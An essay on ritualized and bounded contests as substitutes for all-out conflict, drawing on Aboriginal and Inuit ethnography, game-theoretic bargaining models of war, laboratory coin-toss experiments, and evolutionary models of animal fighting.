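# Ritualized and bounded contests as substitutes for decisive conflict

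## What a bounded contest is

On Melville and Bathurst Islands, off northern Australia, a group of Tiwi men who had admitted a wrong once lined up opposite the men they had wronged. Each wronged man threw spears and clubs at the man facing him. The guilty men defended themselves but threw nothing back, and in this way took a mild punishment.

A bounded contest is a struggle between rivals in which agreement, custom or tacit understanding limits the means, participants, place, duration or stakes. Its opposite is decisive conflict, an unrestricted fight in which one side tries to impose its will on the other or remove it. Duels of champions, trials by combat, ritual battles, sporting matches and arbitration can all be bounded contests, and so can a war in which both armies leave certain weapons unused. Bounded contests are appealing because they bring a dispute to some kind of end with far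 fewer deaths than an unrestricted war. But the losing side often still has its weapons and most of its fighters, and may prefer to keep fighting. AI agents that bargain for their owners would face the same problem, as would the companies and governments that compete to build them.

### Imposed fights and agreed fights

Anthropologists have often called limited fights "ritual wars". In *The war of concepts*, the anthropologist Christophe Darmangeat (2026) thinks the label mostly hides embarrassment. "Ritual" can mean that the fighters expect some magical effect, or only that they follow set forms, as people do at a graduation ceremony. Ordinary armies follow set forms too, when they salute and raise flags. Darmangeat proposes classifying each fight before the war or feud it belongs to, by whether one side imposed the fight or both agreed to it, and by whether the fighters meant it to end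 a dispute.

Darmangeat calls a fight "conventionary" only if both sides fix the time, the place, the numbers and the definition of victory beforehand. A plainer term is "agreed contest". Two armies that both refrain from using poison gas are fighting a bounded war, but not an agreed contest, because they have not agreed on what would count as winning.

| | One side imposes the fight | Both sides agree to the fight |
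|---|---|---|
| Meant to end a dispute | Battle in a war; revenge killing in a feud | Regulated battle in Aboriginal Australia |
| Not meant to end a dispute | Tupinamba raid for captives | Venetian "war of the fists"; modern sport |

War and feud belong in the same category because both aim at an eventual peace, war by defeating the enemy and feud by evening the losses. In *Murngin Warfare*, Warner (1931) recorded some seventy deadly battles over twenty years in north-east Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, and traced fifty of them to the wish to avenge a relative. Avengers generally tried to inflict the same injury that their own group had suffered, but people disagreed about whether the losses were even. In fifteen of the fifty cases, the avengers knowingly went against custom because they felt that their enemies had earlier killed the wrong people.

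Other scholars distinguish war from feud differently. Helbling defines war as armed conflict between political units, and feud as above all a family's legitimate right to avenge a homicide. Darmangeat replies that the identity of the actor cannot define the act, and that the criterion is hard to apply. He notes that two specialists reached opposite conclusions about whether Tiwi hostilities were war, and neither explained why Tiwi groups should or should not count as political units. Darmangeat's definition is more useful for studying bounded contests because it depends on what the fighters were trying to achieve.

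In the sixteenth century, the Tupinamba of Brazil fought with no thought of peace. Their expeditions, sometimes thousands strong, brought home half a dozen prisoners at best, whom they killed and ate on important occasions. They believed their enemies had always been their enemies and wanted them to remain so.

Agreed fights that end a dispute differ greatly from those fought without one. In *Debate, end of the first day* (Société Préhistorique Française, 2026), the record of a conference discussion, Darmangeat describes Australian fights with 200 men on each side. As soon as one man is seriously injured, everybody stops and the two sides celebrate together. In Venice, by contrast, two districts fought each other in various forms for eight centuries over honour and identity, with no quarrel to settle and no expectation that the fighting would end the rivalry. The Aztec "flowery war" for sacrificial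 captives is the best-known example of an agreed fight without a dispute, but also the least well supported. The evidence is indirect and contradictory, and Darmangeat doubts that the institution existed.

At the same conference, Pierre Lemonnier, who works on New Guinea, questioned the use of these categories. He remarked that feuds turn into wars and wars into feuds, and asked what anyone gains by naming them. Darmangeat conceded that borderline cases exist but answered that without a separate word, observers who see two armed crowds will write "war". In 2019 he had himself cited the *ganygarr* as evidence that the people of Arnhem Land waged war. This was an agreed battle in which trickery and surprise were both allowed. He now says that it was not war, because it needed the consent of both sides, was meant to end the conflict for good, and apparently did not let the winner impose anything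 on the loser.

He also points out that states, as they formed, abolished almost every kind of collective fight except war. As a result, much of the evidence about agreed battles comes from stateless societies, often from the last years before a colonial government stopped the fighting.

### Two ways to limit an agreed fight

People who agree to fight can reduce the harm by choosing milder weapons or an earlier stopping point. They can also send fewer fighters to represent everyone else. Darmangeat treats these as two separate scales, and a contest can be high on one and low on the other.

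A regulated battle of the Australian kind involves whole groups and is limited only by the rule about when to stop. A duel of champions, such as the legendary one between David and Goliath, limits the number of fighters instead. The fight may well be to the death, but only two people risk dying. Intermediate numbers are possible, as in Herodotus's story of three hundred Spartans against three hundred Argives. The *ganygarr* had neither limit. Warner reported two of them, with fourteen and fifteen dead, which is a heavy loss for small communities.

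The Inuit song duel, in which two people with a quarrel sang insults at each other before an audience, involved no physical violence, so it sits at the far end of the first scale. Its place on the second scale is less clear, because it had only two contestants but they do not seem to have sung on behalf of groups. In *Traditional Aboriginal and Inuit Judicial Proceedings*, Darmangeat finds that collective procedures of any kind were almost absent in the eastern Arctic. Song duels are therefore weak evidence about whether a whole people would accept defeat because its singer lost.

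Choosing who fights lowers the number of casualties. According to *The Organizing Principles of Aboriginal Justice* (Darmangeat, 2022), it also reflects a willingness to confine the effects of the case. An even fight meant that nobody had admitted fault, while an uneven one, like the Tiwi case, meant that somebody had.

Battles fought by agreement were generally less deadly than raids and ambushes in the best count, which comes from *Vanished Wars of Australia* (Darmangeat 2019). Its database covers 165 collective conflicts between 1803 and 1951, drawn mainly from accounts by settlers, travellers and castaways and a few Aboriginal autobiographies. It contains 92 open battles, which the two sides fought at a place they had agreed on. Three of these killed ten people or more, and 37 killed nobody. Of the 29 raids and ambushes, twelve killed ten or more and one killed nobody.

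The gap is large, but agreement did not necessarily cause it. People who wanted to kill many enemies chose surprise, and people who could still arrange a date and a place with their rivals were already on tolerable terms. Darmangeat reads the arrangement as a sign that relations between the groups still worked. The record is probably uneven too, because a big daytime battle attracted witnesses, whereas a night raid that killed nobody may have left no trace in any settler's diary. That would make raids look deadlier than they were on average. Still, these battles were not shams, since 27 of the 92 killed one or two people and another 21 killed between three and nine.

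### Deciding a dispute and venting it

In his survey of the ethnography, Darmangeat finds that the result hardly mattered in most agreed fights. The fight settled the quarrel simply by taking place. Both sides let out their resentment, and a public reconciliation followed, often at one of the large Australian gatherings known as corroborees. The result did matter in judicial duels, where the victor's claim became legitimate and the loser had to give up his own, but these do not seem to have been the usual form of agreed fight.

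Two rarer forms also had no prize. In one, the fight carried out a punishment that the guilty side had already accepted, as among the Tiwi. Among the Jinibara of Queensland, the guilty group chose a single champion to take the blows for all of them. In the other form, which ethnographers have described among the Dani and the Kamanuku of New Guinea, the two sides fought by rules until their losses balanced.

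Darmangeat gives no count to support "most cases", and part of his evidence is that descriptions leave it unclear who won. An outside observer might easily have missed a result that was plain to the fighters. Still, the reconciliations are hard to explain if one side had just lost something it valued, and the general claim seems likely to be right, at least for Australia.

A contest can decide a dispute, or it can let people air the dispute so that they can make peace. In the song duels, it is hard to tell which is happening. The Inuit columnist Qitsualik, who never saw a duel and relies on written accounts, describes in *Nunani* a neutral authority, generally an elder, who presided while the audience laughed at the lines it liked and met the others with silence. In effect, the audience's laughter drove the loser out of the contest. That sounds like a verdict, and Robert-Lamblin (1984), in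 *L'expression de la violence dans la société ammassalimiut (Côte orientale du Groenland)*, writes that in East Greenland the group could arbitrate serious conflicts this way.

*Attack, Defense and Counter-Attack in the Inuit Duel Songs of Ammassalik* (Plantin, 2020) studies songs from the same part of Greenland but concludes that the duel was an emotional release and a show, not essentially a court. Singers facing an accusation sometimes answered it seriously, but they also joked, or ignored it and accused the accuser. *Conflict Management in a Modern Inuit Community* (Briggs, 2000) holds that the songs concealed the real reason for the quarrel and left no room for rebuttal, and that the better performer won. The singers Plantin studied did rebut accusations, so customs may have differed from place to place. On both accounts, a duel could have a winner without anyone ruling on the original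 complaint. Briggs adds that the duel let the two opponents rejoin the community.

The difference matters for anyone who hopes to copy these arrangements. The loser of a contest over a valley has to give up the valley, whereas a contest that vents a quarrel may have no loser, or one who gives up little. Of the 80 Australian conflicts whose cause Darmangeat could identify, only three concerned territory; nearly all the rest concerned rights over women or revenge. The Australian record is therefore much more useful for learning how to calm people with a grievance than for learning how to divide land or power.

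### Terms from game theory

Political scientists and economists use a small set of terms to explain why rivals fight and why they keep agreements. They developed many of these terms to study states, but the terms apply just as well to a quarrel between villages.

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) begins with a puzzle. War is costly, so whatever its result, both sides would have done better to agree on that result beforehand. Suppose two villages claim land worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 20. A village's *war value*, what it expects to get from fighting after the costs, is then 50 − 20 = 30. Both villages would do better with any division that gives each more than 30, and these divisions make up the *bargaining range*. Tossing a coin for all the land would also be better than war, since each village would expect 50, provided the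 loser honoured the toss.

Fearon gives two main reasons why rivals still fight. One is *private information*. Each village knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and it has a motive to exaggerate them because a village that looks strong gets a better deal. The other village therefore has little reason to believe its claims. A contest might help if the result gives some evidence of who would win a war, as a battle between picked warriors does and a song duel does not.

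The other reason is a *commitment problem*. Both sides would prefer some deal to war, but one of them would later gain by breaking it, and the other knows this. In the coin toss, for example, the village that loses has no land, but its fighters are unhurt and war is still worth 30 to it. A people whose champion has just died is in much the same position. Fearon also allows that some things, such as a throne, may be impossible to divide, but he finds this explanation less convincing. Rivals could in principle take turns or draw lots for a throne, and Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are also commitment problems.

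An agreement that survives this difficulty without outside help is *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party prefers to keep it, given what the others will do. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) describes agreements in which no third party judges whether somebody has broken the terms or sets the damages, and the injured party can only end the agreement. Each side therefore compares what it would gain by cheating with the future benefits it would lose if caught. Two villages that trade and intermarry have much more to lose than two that never expect to meet again. For both pairs, cheating is more tempting when the *stake*, the difference between what the winner and the loser receive, is large.

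Limits can also hold without negotiation. A *focal point* is an outcome or limit that rivals converge on because each expects the other to see it as the obvious one. "Stop at the first serious wound" is a better candidate than "stop when the fighting has gone far enough", because everyone on the field can see when a serious wound has happened. The term goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how opponents can have interests in common. Schelling (1980) recalls a fellow scholar of nuclear strategy who had known that conflict and common interest could coexist, but had thought they were separable. Superpowers may have found focal points too. The economist Robert Sugden suggested to the American Economic Association that American inaction when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, and the Soviet retreat over Cuba, may have reflected a tacit agreement to give way in each other's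 sphere of influence.

### Three questions for every case

*Did the contest replace the larger fight?* This is the hardest question to answer, because nobody can observe a war that did not happen. The existence of a contest proves little, since the Dani and the Kamanuku held regulated battles but also fought without restraint, and had a separate name for each kind of fighting. Darmangeat also doubts that international sport substitutes for war, because it sustains national feeling that people may later mobilise for other purposes.

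The loser of a bounded contest may comply with the result because it fears a war it would lose, the gods, the contempt of its neighbours, or the end of a profitable relationship. It may also have lost so little that fighting on is not worth the trouble. Where a contest has no loser, we need to explain why both sides went home.

Groups that had agreed to a regulated battle sometimes hid extra men, brought forbidden weapons or kept fighting past the agreed end. Darmangeat says that regulated battle is still a valid category despite such tricks, just as exchange is despite theft. That is a fair point about definitions, but a people about to stake its land on a duel would want to know how often the other side cheats. Some Australian battles went beyond their limits because one side had planned it, and others possibly because tempers rose during the fighting. Inspecting weapons beforehand might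 prevent planned violations but would do little about anger.

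## Bargaining models: when a loser accepts the result

Even if nobody hides extra men or loses his temper, and everyone agrees who won, the loser still has to decide whether to hand over the prize. Political scientists' models of bargaining and war can be used to work out how large a prize a loser will give up. The models leave out religion, shame and the neighbours' opinion, so they describe the difficult case of a loser who complies only when fighting would leave him no better off.

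### Why a lottery is better than a war

Fearon thinks an explanation of a war has to identify what kept the rivals from reaching a deal that both would have preferred. Because war is wasteful, such a deal exists however good the gamble of fighting looks. Historians often say that leaders thought the gamble worth taking, which in his view explains very little. The lack of a government above states explains why nobody stopped the war, but not why the rivals chose something that left them both worse off.

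Rivals for a throne, or any other indivisible prize, also have an alternative that both should prefer to war. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* treats a war over such a prize as a lottery that destroys some of the prize's value. Let the prize be worth 1, let A win a war with probability p, and let the war destroy a fraction d of the prize. A then expects p(1 − d) from war, and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). If they instead draw lots with the same odds, which is called a *costless lottery*, A expects p and B expects 1 − p, so both gain. Even rivals who enjoy taking risks should prefer it, because it offers the same chances of winning without the destruction.

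People do occasionally settle disputes by lottery. According to Fearon, Mafia dons have apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. But Powell's argument shows only that a better deal than war exists. He compares the lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial as long as it is binding. The loser of a draw can still go to war, and so has little reason to accept the result, just as a party who can still go to court has little reason to accept an arbitrator's decision.

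### How large a stake can enforce itself

Powell does not discuss champions or ritual battles, but his model is enough to calculate how much a contest can award. The calculation assumes that both sides know p and d and care only about their expected share. It also assumes that the contest uses up no resources, happens once and does not change anyone's chances in a later war, and that nobody punishes a loser who refuses to comply.

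A will accept any share of at least p(1 − d), its war value. B needs at least (1 − p)(1 − d), so A's share can be at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), which equals p(1 − d) + d. The bargaining range between these limits is d wide. A contest is self-enforcing if every award it can produce lies inside the range.

If two rivals are equally likely to win a war (p = 0.5) and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2), each expects 0.4 from fighting. The loser of a contest that gives the winner 0.6 and the loser 0.4 would accept the result, but only just, since war offers the same expected share. The loser of a contest for the whole prize would rather fight, because accepting the result leaves them with nothing.

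The result of a contest can therefore move no more of the prize than a war would destroy. If a war would destroy little, rivals can safely contest only small stakes. They could safely stake everything only if a war would leave nothing.

Rivals of unequal strength need unequal awards. If A would win a war with probability 0.7, its share must lie between 0.56 and 0.76. A contest that gives 0.6 to whoever wins breaks down when A loses, because A will not settle for 0.4. The two sides could agree to give A 0.76 if it wins and 0.56 if it loses, but A would then get more than half even after losing, so B might doubt that its win was worth much.

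When a prize seems impossible to divide 0.6 to 0.4, as with a throne or a holy place, the winner can sometimes take it and compensate the loser. Fearon points out that the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and that President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war. Nationalism has made such sales harder for governments to defend at home. The payment would also have to arrive with the handover, since the winner could break a promise to pay later.

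So far each side has behaved like a single person. Powell also considers a ruler who has to share the country's wealth with a rival faction. Suppose the faction out of power gets a tenth of that wealth, and the ruler has an even chance of staying in office after a settlement but a 90% chance after a victorious war. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2 as before, Powell's formula implies that the ruler will accept no less than about 0.66 of the prize. The other state will concede at most 0.6, so they fight, although each country as a whole would do better to settle. A contest can fail in the same way if its loser is likely to be overthrown at home.

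### When winning makes the winner stronger

The prize may affect who would win a later war, as when a disputed valley contains a pass that an army would use. Suppose A wins the contest, and taking the prize raises its chance of winning a later war from p to p + Δ, but B can still fight at the old odds if it refuses at once. A will later reopen the dispute unless its share is at least (p + Δ)(1 − d), and B will refuse immediately if A's share is more than p(1 − d) + d. No award satisfies both when the first threshold exceeds the second, which happens when Δ(1 − d) > d.

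With d = 0.2, the limit on Δ is 0.25. If winning the contest would raise A's chance of winning a war from 50% to more than 75%, B should fight now, whatever division A proposes.

Powell derives the same condition for preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival has grown. By waiting, the declining state can get at most the whole prize in the first round and whatever a stronger rival would leave it after that. If both sides are patient enough, it attacks when Δ(1 − d) exceeds d. The two conditions match, as expected, because a side that loses such a contest is a declining state. With Δ at 0.3, the declining state attacks only if a prize one round away is worth more than about 94% of a prize today. A less patient state would take everything on offer now and accept a bad deal later.

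Even this limit is generous, because it assumes the stronger winner will later demand only what it could get by fighting. In an appendix, Powell models bargaining over territory in which the side gaining ground makes all the offers and keeps everything above its rival's war value. A sudden jump in power of any size can then lead to war if both sides are patient enough.

Gradual changes are less dangerous. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's, in which states bargain over ground that is itself a source of strength, as the Golan Heights were in 1967. As long as small concessions cause only small changes in power, the states never fight. Each time, the side that is gaining asks for a little more, up to the most the other will accept without fighting. War can break out when the border reaches a ridge or river where a small concession would sharply change the odds of winning. Rivals might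 therefore do better to split a strategic stake into several small contests than to settle it all at once, although the losing side would keep losing ground.

A contest can also create a jump in power by bringing everybody to the same field. Suppose that attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by f, that waiting for the other to attack lowers it by f, and that fighting destroys a share d of what is being divided. Powell shows that no division is safe when 2f(1 − d) exceeds d. If the rivals are equally strong and d = 0.2, no division is safe when the side that strikes first wins 63% of the time. Rules that keep supporters apart, or make them leave their weapons at home, would lower f and so might do more to keep the peace than rules about the fight itself.

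Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, ran a laboratory experiment to test the claim about patience. One player proposed a division of a prize, and the other either accepted it or chose a costly lottery for the whole prize. The players' odds in the lottery changed during the game, and Tingley varied the probability that the game would continue. When players were more likely to meet again, bargaining broke down more often, especially after they had some practice. Most experiments on repeated games have looked for the opposite effect, because they use games in which neither player is growing stronger and each can punish the other for cheating.

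### When the same rivals meet again

If power stays constant, meaning that winning prizes makes no one stronger, the prospect of future rounds can give a loser a reason to accept the result. Suppose a new prize worth 1 comes up every round, and the rivals draw lots for all of it with the same odds as in a war. If the loser refuses the result, the rivals fight a final war, and the winner takes this prize and all later ones, less the fraction d. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a prize one round away, and can also stand for the probability of another round.

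A loser who complies gets nothing now but expects p in every later round, which is worth δp/(1 − δ). War is worth p(1 − d)/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as war when δ is at least 1 − d. With d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, and it is the same for weak and strong sides because p cancels. Rivals who meet often enough can therefore play for the whole prize, which they could not do in a single contest.

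The Mafia's construction contracts seem close to this case, since there are many of them and none is likely to decide who runs the city. An unusually large prize is more dangerous. With δ at 0.9 and d still at 0.2, a loser will give up a prize up to 2.25 times the usual size but will fight over anything larger. A last round that is known in advance is more dangerous still, because its loser has no future to protect and fights. The loser of the previous round therefore has no peaceful future to protect either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

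The calculation also assumes that peace costs nothing, but two rivals who have just settled a dispute by a contest usually stay armed. In a 1953 letter, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell, who quotes the letter, finds that if both sides are very patient, at least one prefers war when their combined yearly spending on arms is a larger share of their resources than a war would destroy.

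*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) models this problem. Two equal rivals must arm in every round. War destroys part of one round's prize but removes the loser for good, so the winner no longer needs weapons. Suppose the prize is 100, each side spends 10 on arms, and war would destroy 20. Settling gives each side 40 a round. Fighting gives each an expected 30 this round and 50 in each later round. War therefore lowers a side's expected payoff by 10 now and raises it by 10 in each later round, so fighting is better when a side expects more than one later round, which happens when δ is above 0.5.

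McBride and Skaperdas also tested this choice in an experiment where the game had a fixed probability of continuing. Their subjects chose conflict more often when the future was longer, and the difference was clearest when compared with a game that always ended after one round. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on an earlier version of their experiment, objects that heavily armed rivals would destroy more if they fought, and that cooperation is more likely once the model allows for this. This correction is sensible for wars between well-armed states, but it would matter less for villages whose weapons cost little and cannot destroy much.

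A long relationship therefore makes a loser more likely to comply when the balance of power is stable and staying armed is cheap. It makes compliance less likely when the winner will be hard to resist later, or when one last war could end the expense of staying armed.

### What a contest can reveal

A loser that calculates carefully may misjudge its chances of winning a war. As Fearon shows, overconfidence on both sides can eliminate the bargaining range. If the two villages claiming land worth 100 were each certain of winning a war that cost them 20 apiece, each would expect 80 from fighting, and no division of the land could give both of them 80.

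Something like this happened before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chance of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan knew how much its army had improved in the past decade, and it had a far better intelligence service. It could not convince the Russians of this by telling them, because they had no reason to believe it. German leaders discounted a Russian warning in much the same way in July 1914. Their Secretary of State expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and when the Russian foreign minister said that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, it sounded like the bluster they had expected.

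Fearon argues that a signal is convincing only if sending it has drawbacks that might deter a weaker or less determined state. He includes limited military engagements among the possible signals. But even a battle between picked warriors tests only part of what would decide a war. A trial between picked regiments in 1904 might have shown the Russians that Japanese soldiers were better than they thought, but it would have shown them nothing about Japan's spies or plan of attack. Japan would also have had a reason to avoid the trial or do badly in it, since a strong performance would have warned Russia, which could then have prepared.

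A contest can settle a larger stake when it reveals strength. Suppose that two rivals start with no idea which of them is stronger, and that both would treat a victory as evidence that the winner has a 0.7 chance in war. The loser then expects only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from fighting, so the winner can take 0.76. The winner gets 0.52 more than the loser, compared with 0.2 when the result is no evidence of strength in war. In the mountain pass case the loser could still fight at the old odds, but here the loser has learned that those odds were wrong. The calculation assumes that the loser accepts the result as evidence of strength and does not blame bad luck or a poor choice of champion.

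Better information does not always bring peace. Powell argues that Britain moved towards war in 1939 because it became *more* certain that nothing it was willing to concede would satisfy Hitler. He also cites Fearon's finding that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After five years, the fighters usually know each other's strength quite well. A duel would tell them little, and they would still have no way to trust a settlement.

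A side that is favoured in war but not in the contest has the simpler option of refusing to take part. If the contest is a fair coin toss, each side expects 0.5 from it. With d = 0.2, a side whose chance of winning a war is above 0.625 expects more than 0.5 from fighting.

Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014), in *Parity Promotes Peace*, tested this with 180 students. Pairs competed for a prize of 100 "francs" by spending money to raise their chance of winning, and neither player got back what they spent. Each franc the stronger player spent counted 1.5 times as much as the weaker player's in some pairs and 4 times as much in others. In half of the sessions, players could also toss a fair coin for the prize, and the computer enforced the result. In theory, the stronger player should agree to the toss unless they are more than about 2.4 times as strong as the other.

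Players used the coin 63% of the time when their strengths were close, where theory predicted 100%, and 40% of the time when they were far apart, where theory predicted zero. Having the coin available raised a pair's joint earnings from about 45 to 76 francs a round when the players were closely matched, and from about 55 to 76 when they were unequal. When a pair did fight, the stronger player had usually refused the toss. In the unequal pairs, strong players refused more often as the rounds went by, so the 40% might well have fallen further in a longer experiment.

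A weighted coin would solve this problem in principle, because there are always odds at which both sides prefer the toss to the fight. But the rivals would have to agree on the odds, and a side that exaggerates its strength would ask for better ones.

### A coin toss that nobody enforces

The computer in that experiment removed the commitment problem by making the toss binding. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) tested a toss that players could reject. It paired 198 students, who kept the same partners for 30 rounds. In each round, a coin toss provisionally gave one partner a prize of 100 francs. If both accepted the result, the round ended. If either refused, they fought for the prize by spending money, as in the other experiment but with equal strength.

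Players who care only about money should each spend 25 francs in the fight and expect to come out 25 ahead, so the fight wastes half of the prize. A loser should therefore accept any division that leaves them at least 25 francs, but the toss left the loser with nothing. Because everyone knew which round was the last, losers should in theory never accept the result of the toss.

The experiment had three versions. In one, every pair had to see the toss. In the other two, a pair saw it only if both players chose to, which was free in one version and cost each player 5 francs in the other. The results below leave out the first four rounds and the last one.

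| Version | Rounds in which the pair tossed the coin | Losers who accepted the toss | Rounds settled without a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, free | 100% | 58% | 54% |
| Optional, free | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| Optional, 5 francs each | 26% | 78% | 20% |

Most losers gave up the prize even though nothing compelled them to. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest several reasons, including reputation with the same partner and a preference for cooperating, but the design cannot fully separate them. Thirty rounds may also have felt long enough that students behaved as if there were no last one. In an endless version of the game, if refusing to accept one toss meant fighting in every later round, a loser would accept the result whenever δ was at least 0.5.

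Kimbrough and colleagues stress the rise to 78%. They think that paying for the toss signalled a willingness to abide by it, and they advise people who design such procedures to make the parties invest something. But the price seems to have worked largely by keeping out people who would not have cooperated anyway. Only a fifth of rounds in the paid version ended without a fight, and average earnings were slightly lower than in the free versions, at about 34 francs a round compared with 36 or 37.

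Five of the pairs that never paid for a toss each earned a combined total of more than 90 francs a round, more than they could have earned by paying for the toss and honouring it every time. They entered the fight every round but spent almost nothing on it, turning an open contest into a bounded one without being able to discuss it. Kimbrough and colleagues guess that the price of the toss gave these players a focal point for low spending.

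These students were playing for very little. A hundred francs was worth one dollar, so a loser who accepted the toss gave up a fight worth about 25 cents on average. People who would give up 25 cents may still fight over a valley. The students also sat at screened terminals, with no followers to answer to and no deaths to avenge, which could have biased the figures in either direction. Even the "war" in these experiments was a binding procedure, because a student who lost the fight could not keep fighting.

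Laboratory experiments are more useful for showing what makes compliance rise or fall. Tingley notes that researchers have found it very hard to measure how much real leaders value the future, whereas an experimenter can set the chance of another round. Because assignment was random, the difference in strength probably caused the gap between 63% and 40% in the use of the binding coin. There is much less reason to think that 58% of defeated villages would hand over their land.

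## Animal contests: limits without any agreement

Many animal contests stay within limits, even though animals cannot promise to accept the result and nobody forces them to. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but do not attack when a rival turns away and exposes its side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males must kneel with their heads between their knees to fight.

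*The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) used these examples to pose a puzzle. A male that killed its rivals would seem likely to win more mates and leave more offspring, so natural selection ought to produce efficient killers. Biologists usually answered that unrestricted fighting would endanger the species. But if a ruthless male in a restrained species left more offspring than its neighbours, ruthlessness would spread even if the species suffered. Maynard Smith and Price thought that selection for the good of a group works only in rather special circumstances, so they looked for a way restraint could benefit the individual animal.

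### Why all-out fighters do badly

They looked for an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which is roughly a way of behaving that no mutant can beat in number of offspring once most of a population has adopted it. To find one, they simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury. It lost nothing if it retreated unhurt, and short contests added a small bonus. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent.

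A "Hawk" always used dangerous moves. Against another Hawk it lost 19.5 points on average, while a "Mouse", which fled as soon as it was in danger, gained 19.5 against a Hawk. A population of Hawks would therefore not last. A "Retaliator" fought safely until its opponent did something dangerous, and then used dangerous moves itself. Retaliators gained 29 points against each other, while a Hawk among them lost about 18.

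The result was less secure than it looked, because a Mouse among Retaliators also earned 29, so Mice could become more common by chance. Once they made up more than 7% of the population, animals that occasionally tried a dangerous attack would do better than Retaliators. In *Game theory in biology*, a review of fifty years of such models, Leimar and McNamara (2023) note that other researchers soon questioned the numbers too. All-out fighting becomes the winning strategy if a single dangerous move injures the opponent 90% of the time, because whoever attacks first then usually wins the fight.

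### The Hawk-Dove game

A simpler model, which people often wrongly credit to the 1973 article, shows the logic more clearly. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2, and an injured animal loses 10. Hawks fight until one of them is hurt. Doves only display, and leave if the other animal attacks. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 2 or losing 10, so each averages 1 − 5 = −4. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole prize, and two Doves average 1 each.

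| Payoff to | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −4 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Let h be the share of Hawks in the population. A Hawk's expected value from a contest is −4h + 2(1 − h), or 2 − 6h, and a Dove's is 1 − h. These are equal when h is one fifth. Hawks do better than Doves and increase when they are rarer than that, but they injure each other too often and decline when they are more common.

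At this balance, the animals average 0.8 per encounter. A population of Doves would average 1, but a Hawk that appeared among them would get 2 and its descendants would spread. Injuries account for the difference of 0.2. Hawks meet Hawks in one encounter out of 25, and injury in each of those meetings lowers the two animals' combined payoff by 10, an average loss of 0.2 per animal per encounter.

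### Letting the owner keep it

Animals could avoid these injuries if they used some difference between them to decide who gives way. Suppose the owner, the animal that arrived first, fights if challenged, and the intruder leaves. The owner gets 2 and the intruder gets 0. If each animal is the owner half the time, each averages 1, the same as in a population of Doves.

Neither an intruder nor an owner gains by breaking the rule. An intruder that fights meets an owner that fights back, and gets −4 on average instead of 0. An owner that only displays has to share with an intruder that also displays, and gets 1 instead of 2. The same payoffs would also support a rule that the newcomer always wins, so the rule need not reward the stronger or more deserving animal.

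Here the loser gives up the whole prize without anyone forcing it to. In the bargaining models, this could happen only if a war would leave nothing to win. The same condition holds here, because an injury is a loss of 10 and the prize is worth 2, so a fight destroys more than the prize is worth. If the prize were worth 12, an intruder that fought would expect to gain (12 − 10)/2 = 1, so it would do better to fight than to defer to the owner.

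Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners usually win because they are stronger or value the territory more. A field experiment with speckled wood butterflies had seemed to confirm the ownership rule. Males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. The experimenter netted a male, waited until another had taken over the patch, and then released the original owner. The new owner won every time. Leimar and McNamara report that later work did not support this reading. Owners that left a patch for a while without human interference typically recaptured it from the new occupant. In a large outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer in contests over it.

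Another reason to doubt the rule is theoretical. Grafen pointed out in 1987 that respect for ownership makes a territory more worth fighting for, because the winner can expect to keep it for a long time. What an animal loses by being beaten also depends on what it could have had by giving way. An intruder that expects to keep finding every territory occupied has little to lose by fighting. The average of 1 assumes that every animal gets a turn as owner, so it doesn't support a convention that always favours the same side.

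### Finding out who would win

Animals can lose a lot in a contest even when their weapons are limited. Maynard Smith and Price also modelled contests in which neither animal can hurt the other and the prize goes to whichever waits longer. No fixed waiting time is stable, because a mutant that waited slightly longer would always win. In the stable population, waiting times vary at random, and the chance that an animal will wait until its losses reach x falls as e^(−x/v), where v is the value of the prize. When two such animals meet, on average each gains v/2 from the prize and loses v/2 by waiting, so together they lose as much as the prize is worth, even though neither is injured.

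Animals could save most of this effort if the weaker one knew it would lose. Parker argued in the 1970s that the harmless part of a contest lets rivals compare their strength, and Enquist and Leimar later turned the idea into a model called the sequential assessment game. In this model, each push or display gives both rivals a rough estimate of which is stronger. Repetition makes the estimate more accurate, and an animal leaves once it is sure enough that it is the weaker. Displays that take little effort and carry little risk should come first, and more demanding but more informative tests later, so only well-matched rivals should reach the most dangerous stage.

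Many animal contests escalate in steps. Red deer stags roar, may then walk side by side, and may finally lock antlers. *Allometry and Fighting Behaviour of a Dimorphic Stag Beetle Cyclommatus mniszechi* reports 55 arranged contests between males of similar size, which should be the hardest to settle. Three ended without any aggression, and only 14 reached the fiercest stage. The average contest lasted 37 seconds, and the observers saw no injuries.

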